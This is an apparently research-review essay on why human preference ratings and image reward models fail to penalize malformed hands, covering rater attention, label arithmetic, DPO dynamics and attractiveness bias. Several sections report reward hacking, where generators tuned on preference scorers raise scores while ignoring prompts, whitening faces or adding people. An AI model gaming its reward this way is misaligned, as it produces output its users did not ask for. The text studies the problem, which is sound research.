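People do find faults in hands when asked to look for them. Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, showed 100 people 52 generated pictures from DALL·E 2, SDXL 1.0, Midjourney and FLUX.1. Participants knew every picture was fake. They clicked on one or two points that looked artificial and explained why in writing.

Participants picked out a person 69.7% of the time. When they did, the face and hands made up 62.3% of the selected items. That is a large share for two fairly small parts of the body, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of it was hands. Participants also had two clicks, so they could mark the face first and then a hand, whereas a preference rater gives only one answer. When a picture showed a single person or somebody famous, the clicks shifted toward the face.

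A much larger experiment shows how long such a search takes. For *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues set up a public website where visitors judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The main phase used 149 photographs and 450 pictures from Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The team chose the generated pictures because they didn't look fake at first glance. After a visitor's first five pictures, the website randomly limited each viewing to 1, 5, 10 or 20 seconds, or set no limit.

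Visitors recognized 72% of generated pictures as AI-generated after 1 second, 77% after 5, 80% after 10 and 82% after 20. Their accuracy on real photographs also rose from 72% to 77% in the first five seconds, but then stopped improving. One would expect this if some generated pictures had faults that took a while to find, while the photographs had nothing more to find.

Kamali and colleagues also labeled the faults in the 218 generated pictures that visitors recognized less than 80% of the time. Many had more than one kind of fault. The table shows how accuracy on these harder pictures changed with viewing time.

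| Kind of fault | Examples | 1 second | 5 seconds | Gain from 1 second to no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | extra fingers, empty gaze, overlong neck | 59% | 63% | 11% |
| Stylistic | waxy skin, cinematic look | 60% | 63% | 11% |
| Functional | slack guitar strings, a strap merging into a jacket | 55% | 60% | 18% |

Functional faults were the hardest to catch in one second of viewing, and extra time improved their detection the most. Kamali and colleagues point out that these faults often appear away from the main subject, and that catching them also takes some knowledge of the object. Someone who has never held a guitar may look straight at slack strings and see nothing wrong.

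The anatomical row combines faces and hands, so it can't show whether people notice bad faces sooner than bad hands. Individual pictures suggest that some malformed hands are much easier to notice than others. Visitors were right 84% of the time about a picture of three students with malformed fingers, but only 38% of the time about a picture of a woman with a malformed hand, a misshapen table and soft facial skin. Size, position and the rest of the scene probably matter a great deal.

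Accuracy is an imperfect measure of what people notice, because a visitor can call a picture fake for looking too glossy and never see the sixth finger. The written comments are a somewhat better measure. GPT-3.5 sorted 34,675 of them, and 61% mentioned anatomy, while 21% mentioned functional faults. In the 218 labeled pictures, by contrast, functional faults were slightly more common than anatomical ones, at 58.7% and 51.4%. The comparison is loose because the comments also covered easier pictures, but people looking for signs of AI seem to concentrate on bodies.

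People trying to spot AI-generated images have good reason to check the hands. By 2024, bad hands were a well-known giveaway, and anyone who had read a guide to spotting fakes would have known to look at the fingers. Preference raters don't have this incentive and can give an honest preference without looking at the hands, although ImageRewardDB's annotators had some reason to look, because they were given a tick box for body problems.

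Raters also tend to stop looking sooner than people who are searching for fakes. On the two timed pairs, HPDv3's annotators spent about three to five seconds on each picture. Kamali's visitors, who were trying to spot fakes, were still finding more after five seconds.

### Tracking the eyes of raters

The missing evidence is a record of where raters look while they choose between two generated pictures, and it isn't clear that anyone has made one. The public preference datasets include raters' choices but no gaze data, and participants in the eye-tracking studies of generated images did other tasks.

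De Winter, Pfeifer and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Midjourney-Generated Images*, came closest to the layout of a preference task. They showed 255 engineering students a real and a generated picture side by side and asked them to pick the generated one as quickly as possible. The students usually looked at the left picture first. They took an average of 1.9 and 2.4 seconds to answer in the two conditions with published times, so people can compare two pictures after a few fixations. But the pictures showed cars and buildings, which have neither faces nor hands. In one example, gaze concentrated on the front of the car, especially the logo.

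Other experiments used faces alone. Huang, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Human Perception in Distinguishing Real and AI-Generated Faces*, tracked the gaze of 20 people as they judged whether portraits were real. Viewers concentrated on the head, the facial features and anything in the background, and made more and longer fixations on portraits they later called fake. Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, showed 30 people real and generated faces, some with a label stating who or what had made them. Labelled faces got more but shorter fixations. Some of those fixations may have been on the label itself, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about applying gaze data from ordinary photographs to raters, who generally know they are judging generated pictures.

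The best current evidence on where raters look comes from the 2007 experiment in which people rated photographs for interest and from the comparison of body parts in free viewing. Both suggest that raters look at faces early and at hands much less. Because of this and crowding, raters probably miss many small errors in hands, particularly when they choose quickly.

Raters might care more about faces than hands even if they saw both. Zhang and colleagues' viewers had a much better chance of seeing bad hands and still put faces first, though the scoring guide may have biased that result.

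Tracking raters' eyes as they compare two images that differ only in a sixth finger on one hand would help to separate the two explanations. If raters who look at the hand nearly always reject the image with the extra finger, and the others choose at random, the problem is mostly that raters don't notice the finger. If looking makes little difference, raters may not mind the extra finger, or they may look at it without realizing that anything is wrong. To tell which, the experimenters would also have to ask raters after each choice whether they had seen anything odd about the hand.

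## How does a difference in weight decide which errors are corrected first?

Whether a rater misses a sixth finger or notices and forgives it, the label is the same, and hands end up with less weight than faces. With unlimited training, a generator might still learn to correct hands, because even a weak preference for correct hands provides some signal. Real training is limited, so the strength of each signal helps determine which errors are corrected before training ends.

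### How many comparisons a fault needs

The signal for correcting a fault depends on how often the two pictures in a pair differ in it, how often raters notice it, how much they mind it once they notice, and how easily the model can change it. The first three are easy to put into numbers.

Here is an example with invented inputs. A face fault and a hand fault each cost a picture 1 point on the Bradley–Terry scale when a rater notices them, so raters mind them equally. Raters notice the face fault 90% of the time and the hand fault 30% of the time, and choose at random when they notice nothing. A 1-point lead wins 73.1% of comparisons, so the clean picture wins

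face: 0.9 × 73.1% + 0.1 × 50% = 70.8%

hand: 0.3 × 73.1% + 0.7 × 50% = 56.9%

The next step is to work out how many comparisons it takes to tell these win rates from coin-flipping. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the usual formula for a win rate p is

n = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²

This gives about 43 comparisons for the face fault and 406 for the hand fault. A pair is useful only if exactly one of its two pictures has the fault. If 40% of pairs differ in faces and 10% differ in hands, the totals rise to about 107 pairs for the face fault and 4,060 for the hand fault.

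The hand fault needs 38 times as many pairs even though raters dislike it just as much. Most of this difference comes from the notice rate. The number of comparisons needed is proportional to the inverse square of the distance from 50%, so a third of the notice rate requires roughly nine times as many comparisons, while a quarter of the frequency requires only four times as many pairs. A low frequency can mean that the fault is either rare or very common. If 10% of random pairs differ in hands, the generator could be getting hands wrong about 5% or about 95% of the time.

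Even 4,060 pairs is under 1% of Pick-a-Pic's training set, so a shortage of labels can't be the only explanation. But hands probably require well over 4,060 pairs, because the example assumes that someone has already sorted the pairs by fault and that nothing else affects the choice. A reward model has to learn what a malformed hand is from pairs that also differ in pose, lighting and clothes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that language reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance at every model size they tried. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't.

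Filtering the labels for agreement, as Ma and colleagues did for HPDv3, would widen the gap. With nine annotators, all nine must agree to meet their 90% threshold. If annotators judge independently, a pair that differs only in the example's face fault would pass the filter 4.5% of the time, and a pair that differs only in the hand fault would pass 0.7% of the time.

### Raters who saw different things

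Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's answer but is missing from the training data. Whether the rater noticed the finger is an example. In their model, a rater who finds two options equal counts as half a vote for each, like the rater in the example who misses the fault.

Ordinary preference learning provably ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average utility, meaning how much raters like each option on average.

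With the numbers above, a reward model that fitted the win rates perfectly would learn a penalty of 0.89 for the face fault and 0.28 for the hand fault, instead of 1 for each. If raters who notice the hand fault gave it a penalty of 5, the clean picture would win 64.8% of the time and the learned penalty would rise to 0.61, still below the face's 0.89. A stronger dislike would barely raise it further. Even if everyone who noticed the hand fault rejected the picture, the clean picture would win 65% of the time and the learned penalty would be 0.62, the maximum possible at a notice rate of 30%.

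Averaged over all raters, the hand takes away 1.5 points (0.3 × 5) and the face takes away 0.9. The hand is therefore the worse fault on average, but the reward model ranks the face as worse. Siththaranjan and colleagues show more generally that Borda count tends to underweight extreme likes and dislikes when utilities are roughly normally distributed. They point out that this can be good because it stops a few people with extreme tastes from dominating. The underweighting is harder to defend when most raters didn't see the fault, because someone who wants to print the picture may look at it for much longer than they did.

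More comparisons alone can't show whether a win rate reflects how many raters notice a fault or how much it matters to them. A 56.9% win rate could mean that 30% of raters noticed a 1-point fault, that everyone noticed a 0.28-point fault, or that 14% noticed a fault and always rejected the picture. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no learning method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

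A method can sometimes detect that something is missing. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models to output a spread of possible scores for each chatbot response. In one version, differences between responses accounted for 53% of the variation in scores when the training data mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, compared with 89% and 77% when the model was trained on each kind of rating separately. A similar model for images might flag pictures that divide raters, but it wouldn't show that a finger caused the disagreement.

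### One score for every pixel

Suppose the labels do contain enough information about hands. Training still has to apply it to the right part of the picture, and standard DPO for images has no way of singling that part out. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, write the loss for a pair as

loss = −log σ(βδ)

where σ is the S-shaped curve in the Bradley–Terry formula, β again sets how closely the model must stay to the reference model, and δ is how much more the tuned model has reduced its prediction error on the winner than on the loser, relative to the reference model. Because δ is one number for the whole pair, the gradient, which is the direction and size of the change to the model's parameters, has a single multiplier, β × σ(−βδ), for every pixel in both pictures.

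A hand that fills 1% of a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel picture is about 100 pixels across. If the errors are spread evenly, the hand supplies about 1% of the gradient. A face that fills 5%, like the average face in Cerf, Harel and colleagues' photographs, supplies five times as much. Most of the rest comes from clothes, furniture and background that may not have affected the rater's choice.

Differences in the background are partly random, so they tend to cancel over many pairs, while a consistent preference for good hands adds up. The 99% of the picture outside the hands mostly adds noise, which matters more when training is short.

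Reinforcement learning with a whole-picture score has the same problem. *SpatialFlow-GRPO* (Yang, Long and colleagues, 2026) addresses it for image editing, where a model might add the requested dog correctly but get the skirt wrong. The method scores each edited region separately and gives small regions more weight than their share of the area, so a region covering 1% of the picture gets nearly 4% of the total weight. On a standard editing benchmark, OmniGen2 rose from 6.42 to 6.99 when trained with whole-picture scores and to 7.29 with regional ones. FLUX.2-klein-4B gained much less, rising from 6.58 to 6.73 with whole-picture scores and to 6.80 with regional ones.

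Those gains came from several changes at once, and redistributing credit between regions may have contributed less than the others. *CAST* (2026) tested redistribution on FLUX.2-dev by keeping one score per picture and using the model's attention maps to concentrate it on particular regions. One benchmark score rose only from 84.54 to 84.91 and another from 52.73 to 53.06. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) suggests a likely reason the gains were small, which is that redistributing a single score changes how much each region counts but can't reward one region and penalize another. If raters prefer the picture of the six-fingered violinist because of her face, putting more weight on her hand would make the model learn to draw the sixth finger faster.

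Li, Shi and colleagues also tried putting extra weight on the faulty region alone, which reduced the share of pictures with anatomical errors only from 29.3% to 28.3%. This is weak evidence against the dilution argument, because their paired pictures were almost identical outside the faulty region, so there was little dilution to remove. Still, the bigger problem is probably that the label covers the whole picture, and spreading credit over pixels makes it somewhat worse.

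### Four budgets

"Limited training effort" can mean limits on rater time, labels, training steps, or how far the model may drift from the original. Under any of these limits, errors in hands can get less correction than errors in faces.

The time raters spend on each pair affects the notice rate. In the example, if doubling that time also doubled the notice rate for hands to 60%, the comparisons needed would fall from 406 to about 100, and the total rater time would fall by about half. A few extra seconds per pair may not raise the notice rate that much.

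More labels help, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived and tested a rule for how much a model can gain from preference training:

gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted drift, measured as KL divergence (a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another). The experiments used a large language reward model in place of human raters, and the rule fitted the results closely. Going from 100,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 10%, and only if the permitted drift is large enough to make use of them. The rule covers total gain, not the gain on each fault, but it suggests that collecting more of the same labels is a slow way to pick up a weak signal.

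The closest evidence on what a model learns first over training steps also comes from language models. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to answer yes or no to statements that fitted or contradicted a given personality or belief. The model learned a trait faster when its internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart than when they overlapped. When Im and Li trained it on two traits together, it learned the more distinguishable one first, and the other lagged further behind when the difference in priority was larger.

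Their mathematics also shows when a trait with a weak training signal can benefit from one with a strong signal. Each trait has a vector b, the difference between its average preferred and average non-preferred representations. The first training update helps each trait in proportion to the dot product of its own b with the average b across all traits. If one trait's b is three times as long as another's and at right angles to it, the first update helps the stronger trait nine times as much. If the two vectors point in the same direction, it helps the stronger trait only three times as much. If they point in opposite directions, it makes the weaker trait worse.

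Applied loosely to images, this means hands could improve along with faces if both depend on some general skill at drawing people, but could get worse if the pictures with the best faces tended to have bad hands. Im and Li didn't test images, and their theory covers only the last layer of a language model, although they also trained whole models in their experiments.

The limit on drift, or how far a model moves from its starting point during training, most directly explains why developers stop. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. As the language model drifted, its true score, given by the large reward model, rose and then fell, while its proxy score, given by the smaller one, kept rising. This is over-optimization, a form of reward hacking. Training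 past the peak in the true score makes the output worse, so a sensible developer stops there, even if the model hasn't yet learned to draw hands correctly.

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in quality when they trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. With loose limits on how far the model could drift from its starting point, quality peaked after about a quarter of the data and then declined. With tight limits, the models relied more on simple features such as the length of the answer. The equivalent features in a picture might be bright color or smooth skin, and a model that relied on them would be less likely to learn to draw the right number of fingers.

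The limit on drift from the reference model restricts how much each fault is corrected, even with unlimited labels and training steps. Rafailov and colleagues note that, under the usual objective, the best possible model multiplies the reference model's probability of each output by e^(score/β), then rescales. A learned penalty w therefore multiplies the odds of a fault by e^(−w/β). Suppose the reference model gets faces wrong 28% of the time and hands wrong 95% of the time, which fits the example's pair frequencies. With the example's penalties of 0.89 for faces and 0.28 for hands, and a β of 0.5, the best tuned model gets faces wrong 6% of the time and hands wrong 92% of the time.

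Image models also over-optimize rewards. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image model Janus-Pro on several rewards, including HPS, a scorer built from the Human Preference Datasets. Training on HPS made colors more vivid and raised aesthetic scores, but the model got worse at including the requested objects. Its scores began to collapse shortly after 1,200 steps of about 3,000 planned. Artifacts such as duplicated limbs and warped tennis rackets persisted, and none of the existing rewards tested meaningfully reduced artifacts.

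This fits the prediction that obvious qualities improve first, but slow learning may not be the reason for the artifacts. Hong and colleagues tested HPS on 202 pairs in which only one picture had artifacts, and it scored the clean picture higher in 108 of them, or 53%. With so little signal, more training steps probably wouldn't have helped.

Li, Shi and colleagues provide a better test of the drift and step budgets. They trained FLUX.1-dev on pairs designed to differ in anatomy, using three values of β, and checked the model after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps. A higher β or an earlier stop generally protected overall image quality but gave less anatomical improvement. So the precautions against over-optimization reduced anatomical repair even when anatomy was nearly the only thing to learn. With ordinary pairs, corrections to hands would also have to compete with all other corrections for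 the same budgets.

Developers can let a model drift somewhat further from its reference model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that models trained with and without a drift penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty mostly delayed the hacking. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) points out that early stopping can end training while a model could still improve. *GARDO* (2025) describes penalizing only selected pictures and replacing the reference model with a newer one once drift passes a threshold, so that training can continue. A small repair needn't require much drift. Gao and colleagues observe that tiny, well-targeted changes can alter a model's behavior a lot, but whole-picture feedback doesn't target hands.

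### Fresh pairs and fixed datasets

If raters keep judging new pictures from the improving model, the training signal should shift partly from faces to hands as face faults become rarer. The signal for a fault here is the share of pairs that differ in it, multiplied by how far the clean picture's win rate exceeds 50%. At the start of the example, hands supply about 8% of the combined signal from faces and hands. Once only 5% of pairs differ in face faults, hands supply 40%, even if raters are no more observant. Raters might also notice more hand faults if good faces leave them more time to look elsewhere.

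Hands could then improve faster and faster, because a generator that gets 95% of hands wrong produces few pairs with one good hand and one bad one. If its error rate falls to 80%, the share of such pairs rises from 10% to 32%.

A fixed dataset doesn't adapt in this way. In the example, 40% of its pairs differ in faces, however good the model's own faces have become. DPO partly compensates, because the multiplier σ(−βδ) shrinks as the model learns to rank a pair correctly, from 0.5 at the start to about 0.05 when βδ reaches 3. Training can therefore shift toward hands even with old pairs. But some training steps still go to mistakes the model no longer makes, and the hands in the dataset may be wrong in ways that the model's own hands aren't.

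*Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) compares the two approaches on Stable Diffusion 1.5. DPO on Pick-a-Pic's fixed pairs beat the original model 57% to 73% of the time, depending on the metric, but did worse than DPO on pairs generated during training. The paper's explanation is that new pairs better match what the model currently produces. The result supports the general argument for new pairs, though an overall win rate can't show whether hands became as accurate as faces. Generating pairs during training also takes more compute, because each update needs new samples.

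Human raters would be too slow to judge new pairs at every step, so an automatic judge usually has to do it. *Diffusion-APO* (2026) describes a system for video in which the current model makes two clips from different random noise and a ranking model trained on human labels picks the better one. A ranking model that had learned even a small penalty for bad hands might do better than a hurried rater, because it could apply the penalty every time. When two faces were equally good, it would pick the clip with the better hands. A ranking model that can't recognize bad hands would choose on some other basis, and the new pairs wouldn't help to improve hands.

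Fresh pairs also depend on the generator sometimes drawing a hand correctly. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey of the corresponding methods for language models, says that training on a model's own output is limited by what the model produces. A fixed dataset has the same limit, since even the preferred pictures may contain artifacts, as *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026) warns. If both violinists in a pair have six fingers, raters can't express a preference for five. *DAPPER* (2025) reports a related limit in robotics. As the researchers included fewer pairs that raters could tell apart, the robot had more difficulty learning, and eventually it failed to learn at all.

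## What do reward models learn from these ratings?

The example of the face fault and the hand fault assumed a reward model that matched raters' win rates exactly. Real reward models learn from pairs of pictures that differ in many ways, and they can learn to use any feature that helps predict the winner. In portraits, one such feature is how attractive the person looks. Most reward models are much worse at detecting visible faults.

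### Attractive faces rank higher

Mannering and colleagues tested whether people mistake a good-looking face for a good picture. They recruited 51 people online and kept the answers of 47. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces from best to worst. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

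The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Cameras don't produce misaligned eyes or extra teeth, so someone judging only how well the pictures were made would have little reason to choose between them. Participants still tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, whether the instruction specified "image fidelity/quality" (p = 0.0018) or "aesthetic preference" (p = 0.0006). The tendency was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028).

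These p-values suggest the effect is real but don't measure its size. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so some may have called a face attractive because they had just put it first. Familiar faces didn't rank significantly higher, so people weren't simply favoring celebrities they recognized. Participants who took longer on the survey showed less bias, but the relationship wasn't statistically significant.

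Mannering and colleagues used the participants' rankings to simulate 10,000 contests and see how this could affect a leaderboard. The contests compared the less attractive real photograph from each set (average attractiveness 34.1) with the more attractive generated face (average 67.9). Leaderboards such as LMArena use Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry scores scaled so that a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of comparisons.

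Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetics reduced the lead by only about a tenth, from 131 points to 117.

The more attractive photographs beat the less attractive generated faces by only 12 Elo points. The difference in attractiveness was also much smaller than in the other comparison, at 9.8 points instead of 33.8. A straight line through the two results would put generated faces about 19 Elo points ahead at equal attractiveness, so participants don't seem to have penalized them for being generated.

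Mannering and colleagues chose the teams to be far apart in attractiveness, so 124 points isn't an estimate of the distortion on any actual leaderboard. Many leaderboard prompts don't ask for people, and two competing models may both draw attractive people.

### The same taste in reward models

The next experiment tested whether reward models share this bias. Mannering and colleagues took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an editing model to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as narrow eyes, rosy cheeks or attractiveness. They made four edits of each portrait for each of 40 attributes, which produced 16,000 pictures. Seven scorers then graded the pictures with the caption "a photo of a face".

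The table shows how strongly each model's scores followed the attractiveness edits. MPS is a preference model trained on ratings of several separate qualities. CLIP and LAION-Aesthetics served as controls because neither was trained on preference pairs. CLIP measures how well a picture matches a caption, and LAION-Aesthetics predicts how beautiful a picture is.

| Scorer | Correlation with attractiveness | Attribute with the strongest correlation |
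|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | attractiveness |
| PickScore | 0.64 | attractiveness |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | attractiveness |
| MPS | 0.49 | attractiveness |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | narrow eyes (−0.39) |
| LAION-Aesthetics | outside its top five | blond hair (0.37) |
| CLIP | outside its top five | heavy makeup (−0.33) |

Many preference models start out as CLIP, so their correlation with attractiveness probably comes from the human choices they were trained on. Detailed captions written by a language model tended to weaken the correlation, and removed it for ImageReward. The bias may therefore be strongest when the prompt contains few details to judge the image against.

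An edit that makes a face more attractive may also make it younger, change its shape or leave fewer traces of editing. Unedited photographs avoid this problem. HPSv3 was trained on photographs as well as generated pictures, and its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's attractiveness labels in each of two photograph collections. Attractiveness would account for about 12% of the variation in score (0.35²), a lot for something that doesn't affect how well a picture is made.

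ImageReward has the weakest bias of the five preference models. Its annotators' instructions focused least on personal taste, and the annotators scored each picture's fidelity before ranking it. This fits the effect of wording in the user study, but ImageReward also has a different architecture from the CLIP-based scorers, so the instructions may not fully explain its weaker bias.

### Why VisionReward missed it

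In the VisionReward checklist, a beautiful face had almost no relation to preference. This is odd, because more than half of the pairs used to set the checklist's weights came from HPD v2, and an updated version of the scorer built on that dataset, HPSv2.1, has the strongest attractiveness bias in the table.

The most likely explanation is that the two experiments measured different things. Mannering and colleagues changed the attractiveness of a face and tried to keep everything else the same. Xu and colleagues used pairs of pictures generated from prompts on all kinds of subjects, and the two pictures in a pair could differ in almost any way.

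As a rough calculation, suppose raters prefer beautiful faces to plain ones 60% of the time, but only one pair in ten differs in facial beauty. The correlation across all pairs would be √0.1 × (0.6 − 0.4), or about 0.06. VisionReward's model judged whether a face was beautiful correctly only 57% of the time, and the earlier correction for noisy answers would reduce 0.06 to about 0.01. A result near zero, like the reported −0.006, is therefore to be expected even if raters do favor beautiful faces.

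The grading scale made this worse by combining beauty and correctness in a single grade. It ran from very beautiful faces down to faces with serious errors, with no grade for a beautiful face with one misaligned eye. A "no" to the question about beauty could also mean an ordinary face or one with serious errors.

VisionReward's questions about excellence also did badly on qualities other than faces. Being very clear has a correlation of 0.111 with preference, compared with 0.284 for avoiding blur. The correlations for beautiful lighting and a beautiful background are −0.026 and −0.019. Either raters punish faults more than they reward excellence, or the model can't recognize excellence reliably. The zero weights don't help us tell which, because the fitting procedure turned every negative weight into zero.

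### What the bias does to generated faces

Mannering and colleagues tested whether training on a reward model changes the faces a generator draws, which correlations alone don't show. They tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. Average attractiveness rose in both, according to a predictor they had trained on people's judgments of real photographs. The generated faces also became noticeably younger and more female. With the small face generator, non-white faces often became white.

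Another test used ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts the random noise it starts from until the picture scores higher. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the average attractiveness of PixArt-α's pictures rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1's score rose too, even though the pictures now contradicted the prompt. In a smaller test with 300 portraits, 61 faces changed from male to female and only three changed from female to male.

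Other combinations of scorer and prompt can shift the gender of the people pictured in the opposite direction. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) used ReNO with several scorers and three generators. When they optimized for ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures of women turned into pictures of men. Their prompts for this test named occupations, such as a doctor at a hospital, and reward models scored men higher for many jobs, including some that women mostly do. This may explain why their result differs from the one Mannering and colleagues got with plain portraits.

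Optimizing for HPS turned 89% of non-white faces white, and optimizing for ImageReward did the same to 76%. Optimizing for PickScore raised the share of sexualized pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Little of this has to do with drawing a face correctly. Abdel Magid and colleagues measured all of this with automatic classifiers, so the exact figures are less certain than the general pattern.

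A reward model can lead a generator to add people the prompt didn't ask for. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator for 500 steps using HPSv3 as the reward model, then prompted it for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. The generator added a person, and HPSv3 still gave the picture a high score. This is one example, but it fits VisionReward's finding that raters slightly favor pictures with faces.

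### Taking attractiveness out of the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. Their correction is

corrected score = original score + β₀ × attractiveness + β₁

They chose the two constants, β₀ and β₁, to balance keeping the corrected score close to the original against minimizing how much a face's attractiveness reveals about that score. They fitted the constants on 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested them on another 9,000.

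The correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across all 20 combinations of four scorers and five generators, correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the correction and from −0.01 to 0.11 after it.

The correction requires few resources, but it relies on an attractiveness predictor that has its own biases. It also needs to be switched off when the prompt asks for an attractive person. Mannering and colleagues tested it on scores but didn't train a generator on the corrected scores, so its effect on generated faces is still unknown.

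The correction also can't help a reward model detect errors it missed before, such as a misshapen iris. It could even make the model slightly worse at penalizing them. If misshapen eyes make a face less attractive, removing the effect of attractiveness also removes some of the penalty for misshapen eyes.

### Clean pictures and faulty ones

Drawing an attractive face when the prompt asks for an unattractive one is an example of reward hacking. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes reward hacking in images as scores rising while people judge the pictures to be worse.

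Reward models can also fail to discourage a fault. If a model gives a picture the same score whether a hand has five fingers or six, training on that score won't push the generator toward five, so the hand can stay wrong even without reward hacking.

Hong and colleagues tested for this using the 202 pairs on which HPS did little better than chance. People had labeled which picture in each pair had artifacts, and the team ran seven other existing scorers on the same pairs. The table shows how often each scorer gave the clean picture the higher score. Accuracy counts a tie as half right.

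| Scorer | What it measures | Clean picture higher | Tie | Faulty picture higher | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | human preference | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| UnifiedReward | quality and match with the prompt | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| Grounding DINO | requested objects | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | match with the prompt | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| HPS | human preference | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
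| DeQA | image quality | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| Aesthetic Score | beauty | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| MANIQA | image quality | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39% |

With 202 pairs, random guessing would be right between about 43% and 57% of the time in 95 tests out of 100. HPS did no better than chance. Aesthetic Score and MANIQA did worse, which suggests that something else in the faulty pictures raised their scores, perhaps stronger color or more detail. Grounding DINO and ORM mostly gave ties, because an object with a small flaw, such as a toaster with a warped corner, still counts as that object.

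HPS may still lower scores slightly for artifacts, despite the 53% result. The paired pictures share a prompt but seem to be separate generations, so they can differ in color, layout and much else. A richer background could raise a picture's score by more than a fault lowers it. But a penalty that small is little better than none for training on ordinary pictures.

The labels also record faults rather than preferences. If most people would have picked the prettier picture despite its fault, HPS predicted their choice correctly, and the problem is in the ratings. Nobody asked raters to choose a picture from each of these 202 pairs, so the test can't show how much of the problem comes from people and how much from the model.

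Not all of the artifacts are anatomical, so the 53% figure doesn't measure how HPS treats hands either. The four example pairs show shoes with a chair, a table with a hat, a bird above a pair of scissors, and a handbag beside a toaster. HPS scored the faulty picture higher in all of them.

In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) designed a test that comes closer to isolating anatomy. They located hands, faces, limbs and torsos in good pictures of people and had an inpainting model redraw one region badly, so the two pictures in each pair differ mainly in that region. In their tests of image quality, which also included blurred pictures, small scorers such as PickScore generally did better than open vision-language models. But inpainting may leave traces that natural errors don't have, so a scorer could do well on these pairs without recognizing bad anatomy.

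ImageReward did best of the eight existing scorers on the artifact test and had the weakest attractiveness bias of the five preference models. Both results are what one would expect if the fidelity ratings and tick boxes made its annotators judge faults more carefully, but the evidence comes from only one reward model.

### Training a separate reward for artifacts

When Hong and colleagues tuned Janus-Pro, artifacts persisted under every reward they tried: HPS, Grounding DINO, ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. These included extra limbs, distorted objects, overlapping outlines and, in one picture, a human body merged with a bear's head. A version of Janus-Pro seven times as large showed the same pattern. Janus-Pro may have produced many of these faults before tuning, so the rewards may have failed to remove them rather than caused them.

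ArtifactReward, a proposed remedy, adds a second score to the existing reward. It prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a question about whether a picture contains artifacts. The score is the probability of "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The question started as one line, and a program repeatedly rewrote it using examples that the current wording got wrong, keeping the versions that worked best. This took only about 200 labeled pictures.

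ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied in two, for an accuracy of 80%. If the pictures used to tune the question overlap with the test pairs, this figure is somewhat too high.

The next table shows what happened when Hong and colleagues added ArtifactReward to HPS during training. GPT-4o graded the pictures on the WISE benchmark, where higher scores are better.

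| Training | Realism, small Janus-Pro | Aesthetics, small | Realism, large Janus-Pro | Aesthetics, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.547 | 0.553 |
| HPS | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.475 | 0.653 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.576 | 0.547 | 0.661 | 0.582 |

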